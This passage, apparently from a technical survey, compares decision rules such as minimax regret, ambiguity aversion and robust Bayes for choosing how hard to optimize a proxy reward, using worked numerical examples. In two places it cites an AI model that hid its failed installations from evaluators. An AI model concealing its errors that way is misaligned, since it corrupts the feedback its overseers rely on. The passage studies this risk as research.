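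These results average regret over the decision maker's own random draws, as Savage also did. This averaging affects Dennis and colleagues' theorem about success and failure. In another of their examples, one option pays 75 in all five possible situations. Each of five other options pays 100 in four situations and 0 in the remaining one, which is different for each option. A payoff of at least 75 counts as a success. The steady option has a maximum regret of 25 and the others have a maximum regret of 100, so minimax regret selects the steady one. But choosing among the other five at random has an average payoff of 80 in every situation, and so a regret of only 20. A decision maker who may randomize would therefore prefer the random choice, even though it fails one time in five.

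### Using regret to choose the next question

Minimax regret can show which information is worth collecting. Regan and Boutilier studied agents with a partly unknown reward function. For each action in each state, the developer knows only an upper and a lower limit on the reward. Their program finds the minimax regret policy as follows:

1. Choose the policy with the smallest largest regret over a short list of possible reward functions.
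2. Search all permitted reward functions for the one under which this policy has the largest regret.
3. If that regret is larger than step 1 indicated, add the reward function to the list and repeat. Otherwise, stop.

The second step is slow for large problems, but a faster approximation changed the minimax regret by well under 10% on average.

The program then asks the user whether one reward is above the midpoint of its limits. To choose which reward to ask about, it multiplies the gap between each reward's limits by how often the agent would receive that reward under either the current policy or the rival policy that outperforms it most in step 2. It picks the reward with the highest result. A reward that the agent would never receive under either policy doesn't affect the regret between them, however uncertain the reward is.

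Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 randomly generated problems with 50 unknown rewards each, using simulated users who always answered correctly. The method found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average, and reduced the largest regret to zero after fewer than 100. Most of the uncertainty remained, since the combined width of the limits was still 67.8% of its original value. A simpler method that always halved the widest gap between limits reduced the combined width to 15.6%, but its regret fell more slowly.

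A second test used a problem with 900 unknown rewards, in which a program divides computing resources between two servers. Regret was close to zero after 200 regret-based questions, which covered only 12% of the rewards. Questions chosen by the worst-case rule covered 68%. In both tests, the regret-based questions even led to a better worst-case value than the worst-case rule's questions, except at the very start in the random problems.

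We can apply the same idea to the running example. If β can be anywhere between β_low and β_high, the smallest achievable largest regret is

(α²/4)·(1/√β_low − 1/√β_high)²

Suppose a test can show whether β is above some value b. Setting b = 0.36 reduces the largest regret from 0.31 to 0.08, whichever result the test gives. Setting b at the midpoint, 0.5, leaves a largest regret of 0.17 if β turns out to be below that. The better threshold is closer to the sturdy, low-β end because a difference of 0.1 in β changes the ideal pressure much more there.

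### Learning from labels of unknown quality

A developer may also be unsure how reliable the answers are. Che and colleagues study a learner who judges which of two states is true from signals of unknown precision. Each signal is correct with a probability between 1/2 (pure noise) and 1. Under the worst-case rule, the adversary would make the signals pure noise, so the learner would ignore them. Under minimax regret, ignoring signals that turn out to be informative also counts as a loss.

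With one signal and even prior odds, the learner should assign probability 3/4 to the signalled state. Someone who knew the signal's precision would assign that state probability 1/2 if the signal were noise and 1 if the signal were perfect. The learner's 3/4 is equally far from both, so it balances the two regrets, as d = 1.25 does in the running example.

In large samples, the minimax regret learner always draws weaker conclusions than the data justify. If the adversary can choose the precision after learning the number of signals n, it can bring the precision closer to 1/2 as n grows, with a gap proportional to 1/√n. Regret then stays above zero however large n becomes. If the precision is fixed at any value above 1/2, the learner eventually identifies the true state, but its error shrinks only like exp(−C√n) for some constant C. For someone who knows the precision, the error shrinks at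 least as fast as exp(−cn) for another constant c. Reducing the error from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore takes roughly four times as many signals under minimax regret, but only about twice as many for someone who knows the precision.

A developer with human labels of doubtful quality could use this approach instead of trusting the labels fully or discarding them. However, it assumes that each label is at least as likely to be right as wrong. This assumption fails for Lang and colleagues' assistant, which hid its failed installations from evaluators. More of these misleading labels would make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

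## Ambiguity aversion and robust Bayes: rules between averaging and the worst case

A developer who has a rough idea of how likely the proxy is to be fragile, but doesn't trust an exact figure, may prefer a rule between the Bayesian and worst-case ones. Economists and statisticians have developed several such rules, many of them to explain the choices people make with Ellsberg's urn.

In the running example, each of these rules selects the same pressure d as a Bayesian developer who assigns a different probability p to the proxy being fragile. The Bayesian choice is still d = 1/(2E[β]), where E[β] = 0.2 + 0.6p. Below, the developer always starts from even odds, which give d = 1. The implied p shows how far a rule moves from even odds towards the worst case, where p is 100% and d is 0.625.

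### Sets of priors

A developer who can't settle on one prior can keep a set Γ of them and choose the pressure with the highest guaranteed average gain:

max over d of [ min over π in Γ of E_π[G(d)] ]

Economists call this maxmin expected utility, and statisticians call it gamma-minimax, at least when there are no data to update on. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2015) describes a common way to build the set, which is to let any other distribution replace a share ε of a baseline prior.

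If ε is 20% and the baseline is even odds, the probability of a fragile proxy can be anything from 40% to 60%. The gain is smaller with a fragile proxy at every positive d, so the average gain is always lowest at 60%. E[β] is then 0.56, and the best d is about 0.89, which corresponds to an n of about 5. The rule becomes the Bayesian rule at ε = 0 and the worst-case rule at ε = 100%.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for the rule in 1989. Their distinctive axiom, certainty independence, is the weaker mixing axiom from the previous section. It covers only mixtures with a sure outcome, here in any proportion. For example, if the developer will use the optimized model for a random half of the prompts and the reference policy for the rest, every gain is halved and the best d is still 0.89.

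The full independence axiom also allows mixing with uncertain outcomes. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) explains that ambiguity-averse people reject it because a mixture can cancel out ambiguity. With Ellsberg's urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow each have an unknown chance of winning, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives a chance of exactly one third, whatever the mix of black and yellow balls. Under the ambiguity-aversion axiom, a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either.

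Bariletto and colleagues also point out that the size of the set reflects both how little the developer knows and how much they dislike not knowing. Someone who sees a developer use ε = 20% can't separate the two.

### Hurwicz's rule

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed valuing an option at h times its lowest gain plus (1 − h) times its highest, where h measures pessimism. In the running example the lowest gain always comes from the fragile proxy and the highest from the sturdy one, so the rule matches the Bayesian rule with p = h. With h = 75%, d is 0.77. With h below 50%, the developer optimizes harder than a Bayesian with even odds would, and with h = 0 they choose d = 2.5.

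The two rules differ when there are more than two error models. Adding a model with β = 0.5 changes nothing under Hurwicz's rule, even if the developer is nearly certain that it is the right one. This follows from the axioms that Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow used to describe complete ignorance. One axiom requires the choice to stay the same when the possibilities are relabelled, which rules out unequal probabilities. Another requires the same when a possibility is split into two identical ones, which rules out equal probabilities.

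Hurwicz's rule can also violate the ambiguity-aversion axiom at any level of pessimism h below 100%. Suppose there are three error models. Option A gains 1 under the first and nothing under the others, while option B gains 1 under the second and nothing under the others. With h = 75%, each option is worth 0.25. A coin toss between them gains 0.5 on average under the first two models and 0 under the third, so it is worth only 0.125.

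Saghafian (2021), in *Ambiguous Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, applied the rule to medication for transplant patients, using a set of candidate causal models instead of error models. In simulations, the loss compared with knowing the true model was smallest for intermediate values of h, but it was below 0.6% for every value, so the choice of h made little practical difference.

### The smooth model

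Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep a single prior μ over the models but don't simply average the gains. They first apply an increasing function φ to the average gain under each model:

E_μ[ φ( E[gain | model] ) ]

This is the Bayesian rule if φ is a straight line, and it gives low gains more weight if φ is concave. The model represents what the developer believes (μ) separately from how much they dislike ambiguity (φ), whereas a set of priors combines the two.

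A convenient choice is φ(x) = −exp(−θx), where θ is the degree of ambiguity aversion. Write G_s and G_f for the gains from the sturdy and fragile proxies. With even odds, the best pressure follows in three steps:

1. The developer maximizes −½·exp(−θG_s) − ½·exp(−θG_f).
2. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to d is zero, so exp(−θG_s)·G_s′ + exp(−θG_f)·G_f′ = 0.
3. A Bayesian developer would have the same condition if their probabilities were proportional to exp(−θG_s) and exp(−θG_f). The implied odds that the proxy is fragile are therefore exp(θ(G_s − G_f)) to 1, which is exp(0.6θd²) to 1.

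The implied odds depend on d, and d depends on the odds, so we need a value of d that is consistent with the odds it implies. For θ = 4, that value is 0.74. The odds are then about 3.7 to 1, so p is 79% and E[β] is 0.67, which gives d = 1/(2 × 0.67), or about 0.74 again. For θ = 1, d is 0.88, and as θ grows, d approaches the worst-case choice of 0.625.

The same function reproduces Ellsberg's choices. Suppose the 60 balls of unknown colour are either all black or all yellow, with equal probability, and the prize is 1. With θ = 4, a bet on red is worth 0.33 and a bet on black 0.16. A bet on "red or yellow" is worth 0.49 and a bet on "black or yellow" 0.67.

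Klibanoff and colleagues' formula long lacked a simple basis in axioms about ordinary choices. Denti and Pomatto (2022) provide one in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*. Their main axiom weakens both the independence axiom and Savage's sure-thing principle. Under the sure-thing principle, if two options have the same outcome in some event, that shared outcome shouldn't affect the choice between them. Denti and Pomatto pay special attention to decision makers who believe that enough data would reveal the true model. This belief fits the running example, where testing at n = 4 can distinguish the two values of β.

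### Multiplier and variational rules

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a rule for economists who have one model but don't fully trust it. An imaginary adversary may change the probabilities, at a cost proportional to how far they move from the developer's prior μ:

min over π of { E_π[G(d)] + λ·KL(π‖μ) }

The minimum equals −λ·log E_μ[exp(−G(d)/λ)], by the same calculation that rewrote the KL penalty as a game against an adversary. The result ranks pressures exactly as the smooth model does with θ = 1/λ, so λ = 0.25 also gives d = 0.74.

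The two rules agree here because the adversary can change only the probabilities of the two error models. If it can change the probability of every outcome, the multiplier rule no longer distinguishes ambiguity from ordinary risk. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) explains that the sure-thing principle distinguishes multiplier rules from others in a broader family. But Ellsberg's choices violate that principle, because the second pair of bets differs from the first only in what both bets pay on yellow. If the adversary can alter the probability of each colour directly, starting from one third each, the multiplier rule is indifferent between red and black. It favours red only if the adversary can alter just the probabilities of the urn's possible contents.

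The broader family consists of variational preferences, which allow any convex cost c(π) for changing the probabilities:

min over π of { E_π[G(d)] + c(π) }

A penalty that is zero for models inside a set and infinite for models outside it gives maxmin expected utility, and a KL penalty gives the multiplier rule. A chi-squared penalty gives approximately the average gain minus 1/(2λ) times the variance of the gain across models. With λ = 0.25, this rule selects d = 0.73.

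Variational preferences satisfy only a weaker form of certainty independence, which preserves the developer's ranking of two mixtures when their shared sure outcome changes, but not necessarily when the mixing proportion changes. The scale of the gains can therefore matter. If the developer with θ = 4 uses the optimized model for only half of the prompts, the best d rises from 0.74 to 0.81 because there is less at stake.

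| Rule | Implied p | d | n | Gain if β = 0.2 | Gain if β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 33% | 1.25 | 12 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Bayesian, even odds | 50% | 1.00 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Set of priors, ε = 20% | 60% | 0.89 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| Hurwicz, h = 75% | 75% | 0.77 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Smooth with θ = 4, or multiplier with λ = 0.25 | 79% | 0.74 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Chi-squared cost, λ = 0.25 | 82% | 0.73 | 3 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
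| Worst-case | 100% | 0.625 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.31 |

### Does ambiguity aversion always mean less pressure?

In the running example, no variational rule centred on even odds can select a d above 1. If the adversary chose a p below 50%, raising it to 50% would lower the average gain and reduce the adversary's penalty to zero, so the implied p is at least 50%. The same limit on d holds for the smooth model because a concave φ gives extra weight to the lower gain, which always comes from the fragile proxy. It also holds for Hurwicz's rule whenever h is at least 50%. Minimax regret selects a d above 1 because it also counts missed gains.

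But this result depends on measuring true value relative to the reference policy under both models. Suppose the reference policy is worth 1 less if the proxy is sturdy, perhaps because the policy's value and the proxy's sturdiness both depend on what users turn out to need. The sturdy case is then the worse one at moderate pressure, and more optimization improves it. The smooth rule with θ = 4 selects d = 1.20, and the worst-case rule selects 1.29. The Bayesian and minimax regret choices stay at 1 and 1.25, because the loss of 1 is the same at every d and so affects neither. An ambiguity-averse developer therefore has to consider how good the unoptimized model is in each case, as well as how much optimization would add.

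### When the truth may lie outside every model

All the rules so far assume that β really is 0.2 or 0.8. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, drop this assumption. They call the models that the decision maker has substantive reasons to consider "structured", and all other probability distributions "unstructured". The decision maker fears that none of the structured models is right, so the adversary may also use unstructured ones, at a cost that grows with their distance from the nearest structured model. With a KL cost, the value of a pressure d is

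min over P of { E_P[V] + λ · min over q in Q of KL(P‖q) }

where Q is the set of structured models and P is any distribution of true value. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues describe the unstructured models as a "protective belt" around Q.

If λ is infinite, the belt disappears and only the worst-case rule over Q remains. They prove that this version of their rule, which they call misspecification neutral, is the only one that always favors an option that is better under every structured model. So the worst-case rule, though it looks extremely cautious, still assumes that the true model is on the developer's list.

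Fear of misspecification can lead a developer to apply less pressure than is optimal under any structured model. Suppose harder optimization makes quality less even, so that the true value of individual outputs is normal with the running example's average and a variance of 1 + d². The KL adversary then lowers the average by the variance divided by 2λ. With λ = 2, the fragile proxy is worth d − 0.8d² − 0.25(1 + d²), which peaks at d = 0.48, or n of about 2, so the developer acts as if β were 1.05. If the variance were the same at every pressure, the adversary would only subtract a constant, and the optimal d would stay at 0.625.

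This rule fails under power-law tails, as the KL penalty does. If a structured model gives large losses a power-law tail at some pressure, the rule assigns that pressure a value of minus infinity, whatever λ is.

The axioms behind this criterion use two rankings. In the first, one option is better than another only if it is better under every structured model, after allowing for misspecification. This often leaves two options unranked, but the developer still has to choose. The second ranking is therefore complete. It matches the first wherever the first ranks the two options, and otherwise places a sure outcome above an uncertain one.

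In the published version of the paper, which extends the theory, Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) show that imposing certainty independence on the first ranking would force the developer to be misspecification neutral, so protection against misspecification requires some dependence on scale. They also allow other ways of combining the structured models. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, explains that this separates the fear that every model is wrong from the attitude to not knowing which is best. In the example above, a developer could apply the allowance for misspecification to each proxy and then average the results with equal weights, which gives d = 0.67.

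With a fixed λ, adding another structured model can lower the guaranteed value but not raise it. But a developer who has added a plausible missing model may reasonably worry less about misspecification and use a larger λ, which pushes the guaranteed value up.

### Trusting part of a model

A KL penalty treats every departure from the model alike. Andrews and colleagues' constrained multiplier rule suits a developer who trusts some features of the model more than others. The adversary still incurs the KL penalty, but must also satisfy certain constraints, such as a known average. The rule combines a constraint rule with a multiplier rule through an axiom called Indirect Pareto. Under this axiom, an uncertain option is better than a sure outcome exactly when the developer can split each into two parts so that the constraint rule favours the option's first part over the sure outcome's first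 part, and the multiplier rule favours its second part over the sure outcome's second.

For example, suppose the developer concludes from records of many earlier proxies that the average β is at most 0.6. The adversary then cannot raise p above 67%, as it otherwise would. With λ = 0.25, the best d rises from 0.74 to 0.83. If the records fixed the average β at exactly 0.5, the adversary could not change the average gain, which in the running example depends only on the average β, so the best d would be 1 for any λ.

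Andrews and colleagues developed the rule for statistical estimation and found that aversion to misspecification sometimes does not change the best procedure. With squared-error loss and large samples, the ordinary maximum-likelihood estimator is still optimal if there are no constraints or the constraints concern only averages. Economists often build a full model but estimate it from only the few features they trust. Andrews and colleagues argue that, under this rule, doing so is a mistake unless the researcher is extremely averse to misspecification.

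### Perturbing the posterior

Watson and Holmes apply similar ideas after the developer has seen the data. They consider every distribution within a KL divergence C of the posterior and look for the one with the highest expected loss. It has the form

π(θ)·exp(λL(θ)) / Z

where π is the posterior, θ now stands for the unknown quantity, L is the loss from a given action, Z rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, and λ increases with C. For a small λ, the expected loss rises at a rate equal to the variance of the loss. If two actions have similar expected losses, the one with less variable losses is therefore more robust. In their illustration, a fictional choice about funding a vaccine, leaving things as they are had the lower expected loss, but the two options were close, and vaccination had fewer very bad outcomes.

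In the running example, a radius of C = 0.02 nats around even odds allows p to reach 60%, as does replacing 20% of the prior. A radius of 0.18 corresponds to the smooth rule with θ = 4, and a radius of log 2, or 0.69, corresponds to the worst-case rule.

Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, welcome the aim but raise several objections. They find it odd that the least favourable distribution depends on the action being considered. With θ = 4, for instance, the implied probability that the proxy is fragile is 79% when the developer considers d = 0.74 and 92% when they consider d = 1. Robert and Rousseau accept using this distribution to test a given action, but not as a belief from which to derive a new action.

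They also warn that a large data set can give a false impression of robustness. Suppose the labels leave only a 0.1% probability that the proxy is fragile. A radius of 0.02 then raises that probability to just 1.25%, and the best d is 2.41, barely below the Bayesian 2.49. If evaluators were fooled and the proxy is fragile, the true value is 2.2 below that of the reference policy. A developer who instead let any distribution replace 20% of the posterior would choose d = 1.56, and the true value would be 0.4 below that of the reference policy.

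Watson and Holmes justify KL by proving that it is the only divergence of its type that gives the same least favourable distribution whether the data are processed in two batches or all at once. Robert and Rousseau doubt that this matters, since the least favourable distribution makes sense only once all the data are in. They also think the radius is hard to calibrate. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, add that if the developer allows too many kinds of misspecification, the analysis may be of little value for the decision.

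### Is ambiguity aversion rational?

The case for ambiguity aversion starts from Ellsberg's choices, which many people still endorse after learning that they conflict with probability theory. Formenti considers these choices defensible at least when the stakes are high. He also reports an argument by Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and Schmeidler that a prior is arbitrary when neither observed frequencies nor a real symmetry supports it. In the running example, even odds on β = 0.2 and β = 0.8 are arbitrary in this sense, because their only support is the lack of a reason to prefer one value to the other.

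Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, reply that the choices look reasonable only because each is a single decision. They published the argument in final form as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009). Translated to the urn with 30 red balls, one of their examples has three steps:

1. A person may pay for a side bet that wins if the ball is yellow.
2. They learn whether the ball is yellow.
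3. If it isn't, they bet on either red or black.

Without the side bet, the plans to compare are "red" and "black", and someone who makes Ellsberg's choices prefers "red". With the side bet, the plans are "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", and the same person prefers "black or yellow". If they stick to their plan, they will therefore bet on black only if they bought the side bet, even though it has already lost. Economists normally consider it a mistake to let a sunk cost influence a decision.

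Someone who doesn't stick to the plan switches to red after learning that the ball isn't yellow, because red then has at least a one in three chance, while black might have none. This leaves them with a bet on "red or yellow", which has a guaranteed chance of one third, when "black or yellow" would have guaranteed two thirds. So they would pay not to learn whether the ball is yellow.

A developer could be in the same position. Suppose they have good evidence that fragile and sturdy proxies are equally common, so they choose d = 1, for an average gain of 0.50. An evaluator now offers a free label, "fragile" or "sturdy". The developer knows that each label is equally likely to appear, but has no idea whether the evaluator tends to be right or wrong. After either label, the probability that the proxy is fragile could be anything from 0 to 100%, and a developer who uses the whole range lowers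 d to 0.625. At the original even odds, that choice gains only 0.43 on average, so the developer would rather not see the label, whereas a Bayesian developer would never expect to lose from free information.

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi argues that such behaviour reflects a trade-off and isn't absurd. Information has positive value even under ambiguity, but receiving it can leave the decision maker unable to carry out a good plan. The developer in the example could avoid the loss by committing to d = 1 before looking at the label. This suggests that anyone who tests in steps should decide in advance how much pressure to apply after each possible result.

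Another remedy is to enlarge the set of priors until the choice planned ahead always matches the choice made later. Economists call such sets rectangular. In the label example, the developer would then choose d = 0.625 from the start, but the enlarged set would no longer imply that the two kinds of proxy are equally common, which the developer knows to be true.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that Ellsberg's choices come from a habit that is useful in everyday life, where someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged it. People carry this suspicion over to experiments where nobody can rig the bet. Under this explanation, caution may still make sense when the evidence behind a proxy can be manipulated, as when Lang and colleagues' assistant hides its errors from evaluators. Al-Najjar and Weinstein criticize only models that weaken the sure-thing principle to allow for a dislike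 of ambiguity, and don't comment on minimax regret.

A Bayesian developer can also reach d = 0.74 without any aversion to ambiguity, by treating φ as an ordinary utility function, so that a poor overall result counts for more than an equally large improvement. The two attitudes lead to different choices only when the odds are known. Suppose a single toss of a fair coin had decided whether the proxy is sturdy or fragile. The Bayesian would still choose 0.74, because a bad result is just as bad when a coin causes it, whereas a developer who dislikes only ambiguity would choose d = 1. So a developer who would be equally cautious whether or not the odds were known doesn't need a theory of ambiguity aversion.

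## What happens to each rule when the assumed error model is wrong

In the running example, the gain in true value is d − βd², and the developer believes β is either 0.2 (a sturdy proxy) or 0.8 (a fragile one). The table shows the d the developer would choose under four of the rules.

| Rule | d | n | Gain if β = 0.2 | Gain if β = 0.8 | Regret if β = 0.2 | Regret if β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
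| Worst-case | 0.625 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Smooth, θ = 4 | 0.74 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Bayesian, even odds | 1.00 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Minimax regret | 1.25 | 12 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

If β really is 0.2 or 0.8, none of these choices makes the model worse than the reference policy. They can if the developer is wrong about the range of β, the shape of the curve or the probabilities.

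### The wrong range

The first two columns of figures below show how each choice of d depends on the assumed range. The third gives the true β at which that choice gains nothing, and the last two show the gain if the true β is twice the upper end of the range or a quarter of the lower end.

| Rule | Fall in d if the upper β rises 1% | Fall in d if the lower β rises 1% | β at which the gain is zero | Gain if β = 1.6 | Gain if β = 0.05 |
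|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 1% | 0 | 1.6 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Smooth, θ = 4 | 0.9% | about 0 | 1.35 | −0.14 | 0.71 |
| Bayesian, even odds | 0.8% | 0.2% | 1.0 | −0.60 | 0.95 |
| Minimax regret | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.8 | −1.25 | 1.17 |

The worst-case rule is the most sensitive to the upper end of the range, but it has the largest safety margin. For the most fragile proxy in the range, the gain returns to zero at twice the pressure the rule applies. The rule therefore does harm only if the true β is more than twice the assumed maximum.

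Minimax regret has no such margin here, and lowering the smaller β makes it optimize harder still.

If β is 0.05, the ideal gain is 5, and every rule achieves less than half of it. However, the ideal gain requires a pressure of d = 10, or 100 nats, which best-of-n could never reach in practice. With n = 60,000, the gain would be 2.66. Minimax regret gains 0.57 more than the worst-case rule if β is 0.05, but 1.25 less if β is 1.6.

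Small errors in d reduce the gain very little. A developer who applies k times the ideal pressure gets a fraction k(2 − k) of the ideal gain. Applying 10% too much pressure loses 1% of that gain, applying half the ideal pressure loses a quarter, and applying twice the ideal pressure loses all of it. A developer who knows β only to within a factor of two should therefore prefer to overstate it.

Errors in the early gain α cause fewer problems. The worst-case, Bayesian and minimax regret choices of d are all proportional to α, so a 10% error in α changes d by 10%. With 200 labels and a measured correlation of 0.70 between proxy and true value, the true α could be about 11% below the estimate, based on the confidence interval given earlier. If β is known, the resulting excess pressure would reduce the gain by less than 2% of its ideal value.

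### The wrong curve

The developer may also be using the wrong formula. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning is d(α − β log d), which peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1, the same two values of β give ideal pressures of about 55 and 1.3, compared with 2.5 and 0.625 for the best-of-n curve.

This comparison exaggerates the problem, because β doesn't mean the same thing in the two formulas. A fairer comparison uses two curves that fit the same measurements. Suppose a developer has measured a gain of 0.45 at d = 0.5 and 0.80 at d = 1. The parabola d − 0.2d² and the curve d(0.8 − 0.144 log d) both pass through these points, but the first peaks at d = 2.5 and the second at d = 94. Real data can also fail to distinguish the two shapes. Rafailov and colleagues found that both fitted their win rates about equally well.

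If the developer treats the two curves as the ambiguity set, the rules choose as follows:

| Rule | d | Gain if the parabola is right | Gain if the logarithmic curve is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| Bayesian, even odds | 3.7 | 0.98 | 2.25 |
| Minimax regret | 9.3 | −7.9 | 4.4 |

The logarithmic curve peaks at a gain of 13.6, so stopping early could mean a large regret. The minimax-regret rule therefore optimizes far beyond the range of the data. The Bayesian rule goes only a little past the parabola's peak, because the parabola falls faster and faster there while the logarithmic curve rises slowly.

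A limit on extrapolation removes most of this disagreement. If the developer won't go beyond d = 2 without new labels, all three rules choose d = 2, where the gain is 1.2 under one curve and 1.4 under the other. Labels collected there would also start to show which curve is right.

### A small chance of a very fragile proxy

Suppose the developer adds a third possibility, β = 50, with probability 1%, and splits the other 99% equally between 0.2 and 0.8. This is a simple stand-in for a very heavy-tailed error concentrated on terrible outputs.

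| Rule | d before | d after |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 0.625 | 0.01 |
| Smooth, θ = 4 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Minimax regret | 1.25 | 0.16 |
| Bayesian | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The Bayesian choice changes least because only the Bayesian rule weights the new possibility purely by its probability. Even so, the 1% possibility accounts for half of the average β and so halves the optimization pressure. A 0.1% probability of β = 500 would have the same effect. If the developer's probability that β exceeds b falls no faster than 1/b as b grows, the average β is infinite and the Bayesian choice is not to optimize at all.

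These results depend on how far true value can fall. With β = 50, the loss at d = 1 is 49 standard deviations of true value. If true value can't fall more than 10 below the reference policy's, the Bayesian choice returns to d = 1, where it would be without the third possibility. The 1% probability of that possibility then subtracts the same amount at every pressure near d = 1, so it doesn't affect the choice among those pressures. The choice switches from about 1 to about 0.5 when the largest possible loss exceeds 24.

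Watson and Holmes consider it reasonable to assume bounded losses in almost all applied problems. But here the developer would have to know whether the bound is closer to 10 or 50, and ordinary labels from the reference policy provide little evidence about that.

A heavy tail alone doesn't cause this behaviour, because an error independent of true value can at worst eliminate the gain. If the third possibility is that optimization gains nothing at any pressure, the average gain is 1% smaller at every pressure, and the Bayesian choice stays at d = 1.

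Watson and Holmes suggest a way to detect decisions that depend on a few extreme cases: sort the possible outcomes from worst to best and plot the running total of their contributions to the expected loss. In this example at d = 1, the ordinary 99% adds 0.495 to the expected gain, and the remaining 1% subtracts 0.49. A developer can see from this that the decision depends almost entirely on whether 1% is the right probability for β = 50.

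Watson and Holmes also describe a trimmed average, which discards the most extreme outcomes at both ends. Trimming 1% from each end would bring the choice back to about d = 1, but only by ignoring the disaster. This makes sense only if the developer thinks the disaster comes from a flaw in the model.

### Choosing the size of the ambiguity set

Hansen and Sargent, who developed the multiplier rule, proposed keeping in the set the models that the available data can't reliably distinguish from the best guess. A statistical test of which of two models produced the data can err in two ways, and the detection-error probability is the average of the two error rates. It is 50% if the models predict the same data and approaches zero as they become easier to tell apart. The developer enlarges the set until its least favourable model has a detection-error probability of, say, 10%.

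To apply this to the running example, suppose a test of best-of-4, with 200 labelled winners and 200 labelled reference outputs, gives a best guess of β = 0.5. The measured gain has a standard error of 0.1, and a detection-error probability of 10% corresponds to a difference in gain of 2.56 standard errors, or 0.26. At n = 4, this corresponds to a difference of 0.40 in β.

| Labels in each group | Range of β | Worst-case d | Minimax regret d |
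|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.55 | 1.69 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 to 0.63 | 0.80 | 1.03 |

With more labels, both rules approach d = 1, the ideal pressure for β = 0.5, but from opposite sides. A larger set lowers the pressure chosen under the worst-case rule and raises it under the minimax regret rule, so a developer who enlarges the set "to be safe" should know which rule they are using.

The method can compare only models that the developer has already thought of. The parabola and the logarithmic curve above predict the same gains at both measured pressures, so their detection-error probability is 50% and both belong in the set. The same is true of many other curves, including one that collapses just beyond d = 1, so the developer has to exclude them with some assumption about the curve's shape. The method also assumes that the labels are right, so it doesn't protect against harm that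 evaluators can't see.

Estimating one number, such as the correlation r between proxy and true value, avoids having to describe a whole curve. The developer can then use the formula for the guaranteed gain from the section on the worst-case rule. With normal proxy scores and exponential weighting, the consequences of choosing the wrong r are:

| Assumed r | True r | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|
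| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.09 |

Understating the correlation by 0.2 does much less harm than overstating it by the same amount, which is a good reason to use the lower end of its confidence interval.

The stopping rule from Karwowski and colleagues similarly depends on an assumed angle between the proxy and true reward. They suggest judging this angle from the learning algorithm and the amount of training data, or estimating it directly if experts can evaluate the true reward. If the assumed angle is too large, the rule still prevents any decline in the true reward but may stop too early. They warn that if it is too small, the result can in the worst case be as bad as optimizing without any safeguard.

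In the earlier example, a developer who assumed 30° accepted a training step at 50° to the proxy's direction. If the real angle is 45°, the true reward's direction could be 95° from the step, and the step would then lower the true reward. A developer who assumes an angle of zero never stops training while the proxy is still rising. Caution also loses true reward, though in the experiments early stopping usually lost less when the angle was small.

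Liu and colleagues chose the r whose policy had the best worst case, a criterion that favours high values of r. For example, the worst case for the same traffic policy is −2,795 if r is 0.1, −268 if r is 0.3, −82 if r is 0.5 and −22 if r is 0.9.

If training solved the problem exactly, this criterion would always favour the highest r on the list. The best policy for a low r has a non-negative guarantee, because keeping the reference policy guarantees zero. Raising r can only improve that policy's guarantee, and retraining for the higher r can only improve it further. With r = 1 on the list, the developer would trust the proxy completely. In the experiments the criterion often favoured lower values, but that reflects how well training worked at each r and is not evidence about the true reward.

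The tomato-watering results raise further doubts. Liu and colleagues selected r = 0.4, whose worst case ranked seventh among the nine values they tried. But it had the highest true reward, and its policy least often showed behaviour that the reference policy never shows, which may be why they preferred it.

The policy trained with r = 0.1 had a reported worst case of −1.34, but its true reward was about 11.7 below the reference policy's on the same scale, so the reported figure was not a valid lower bound. Either the true reward was outside the set, the calculation left out the behaviour that caused the damage, or the estimates used in the calculation were poor.

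When nothing is known about r, Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a moderate value, because training with 0.3 or 0.4 performed best across different assumptions in their traffic and tomato tests. Two simulations are weak evidence for a general default, and a few hundred labels would be a better basis for choosing r.

Watson and Holmes offer a way to detect when a set defined by KL divergence is too large. The developer represents their beliefs by a sample of possible values, such as 1,000 values of β, and calculates how much weight the adversary puts on each. If one or two values receive nearly all the weight, the set is too large, because the rule has become the worst-case rule over the sample. This check can't show that a set is large enough.

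### Adapting to a bias of unknown size

A developer may be unwilling to commit to any size for the set. *Adapting to Misspecification* (Armstrong, Kline and Sun, 2023) develops a method for this situation in economics, where researchers often have two estimates of the same quantity: one that is unbiased but noisy, and another whose stronger assumptions make it more precise but may bias it by an unknown amount b. A developer who has a few human labels and a precise forecast based on the proxy is in a similar position.

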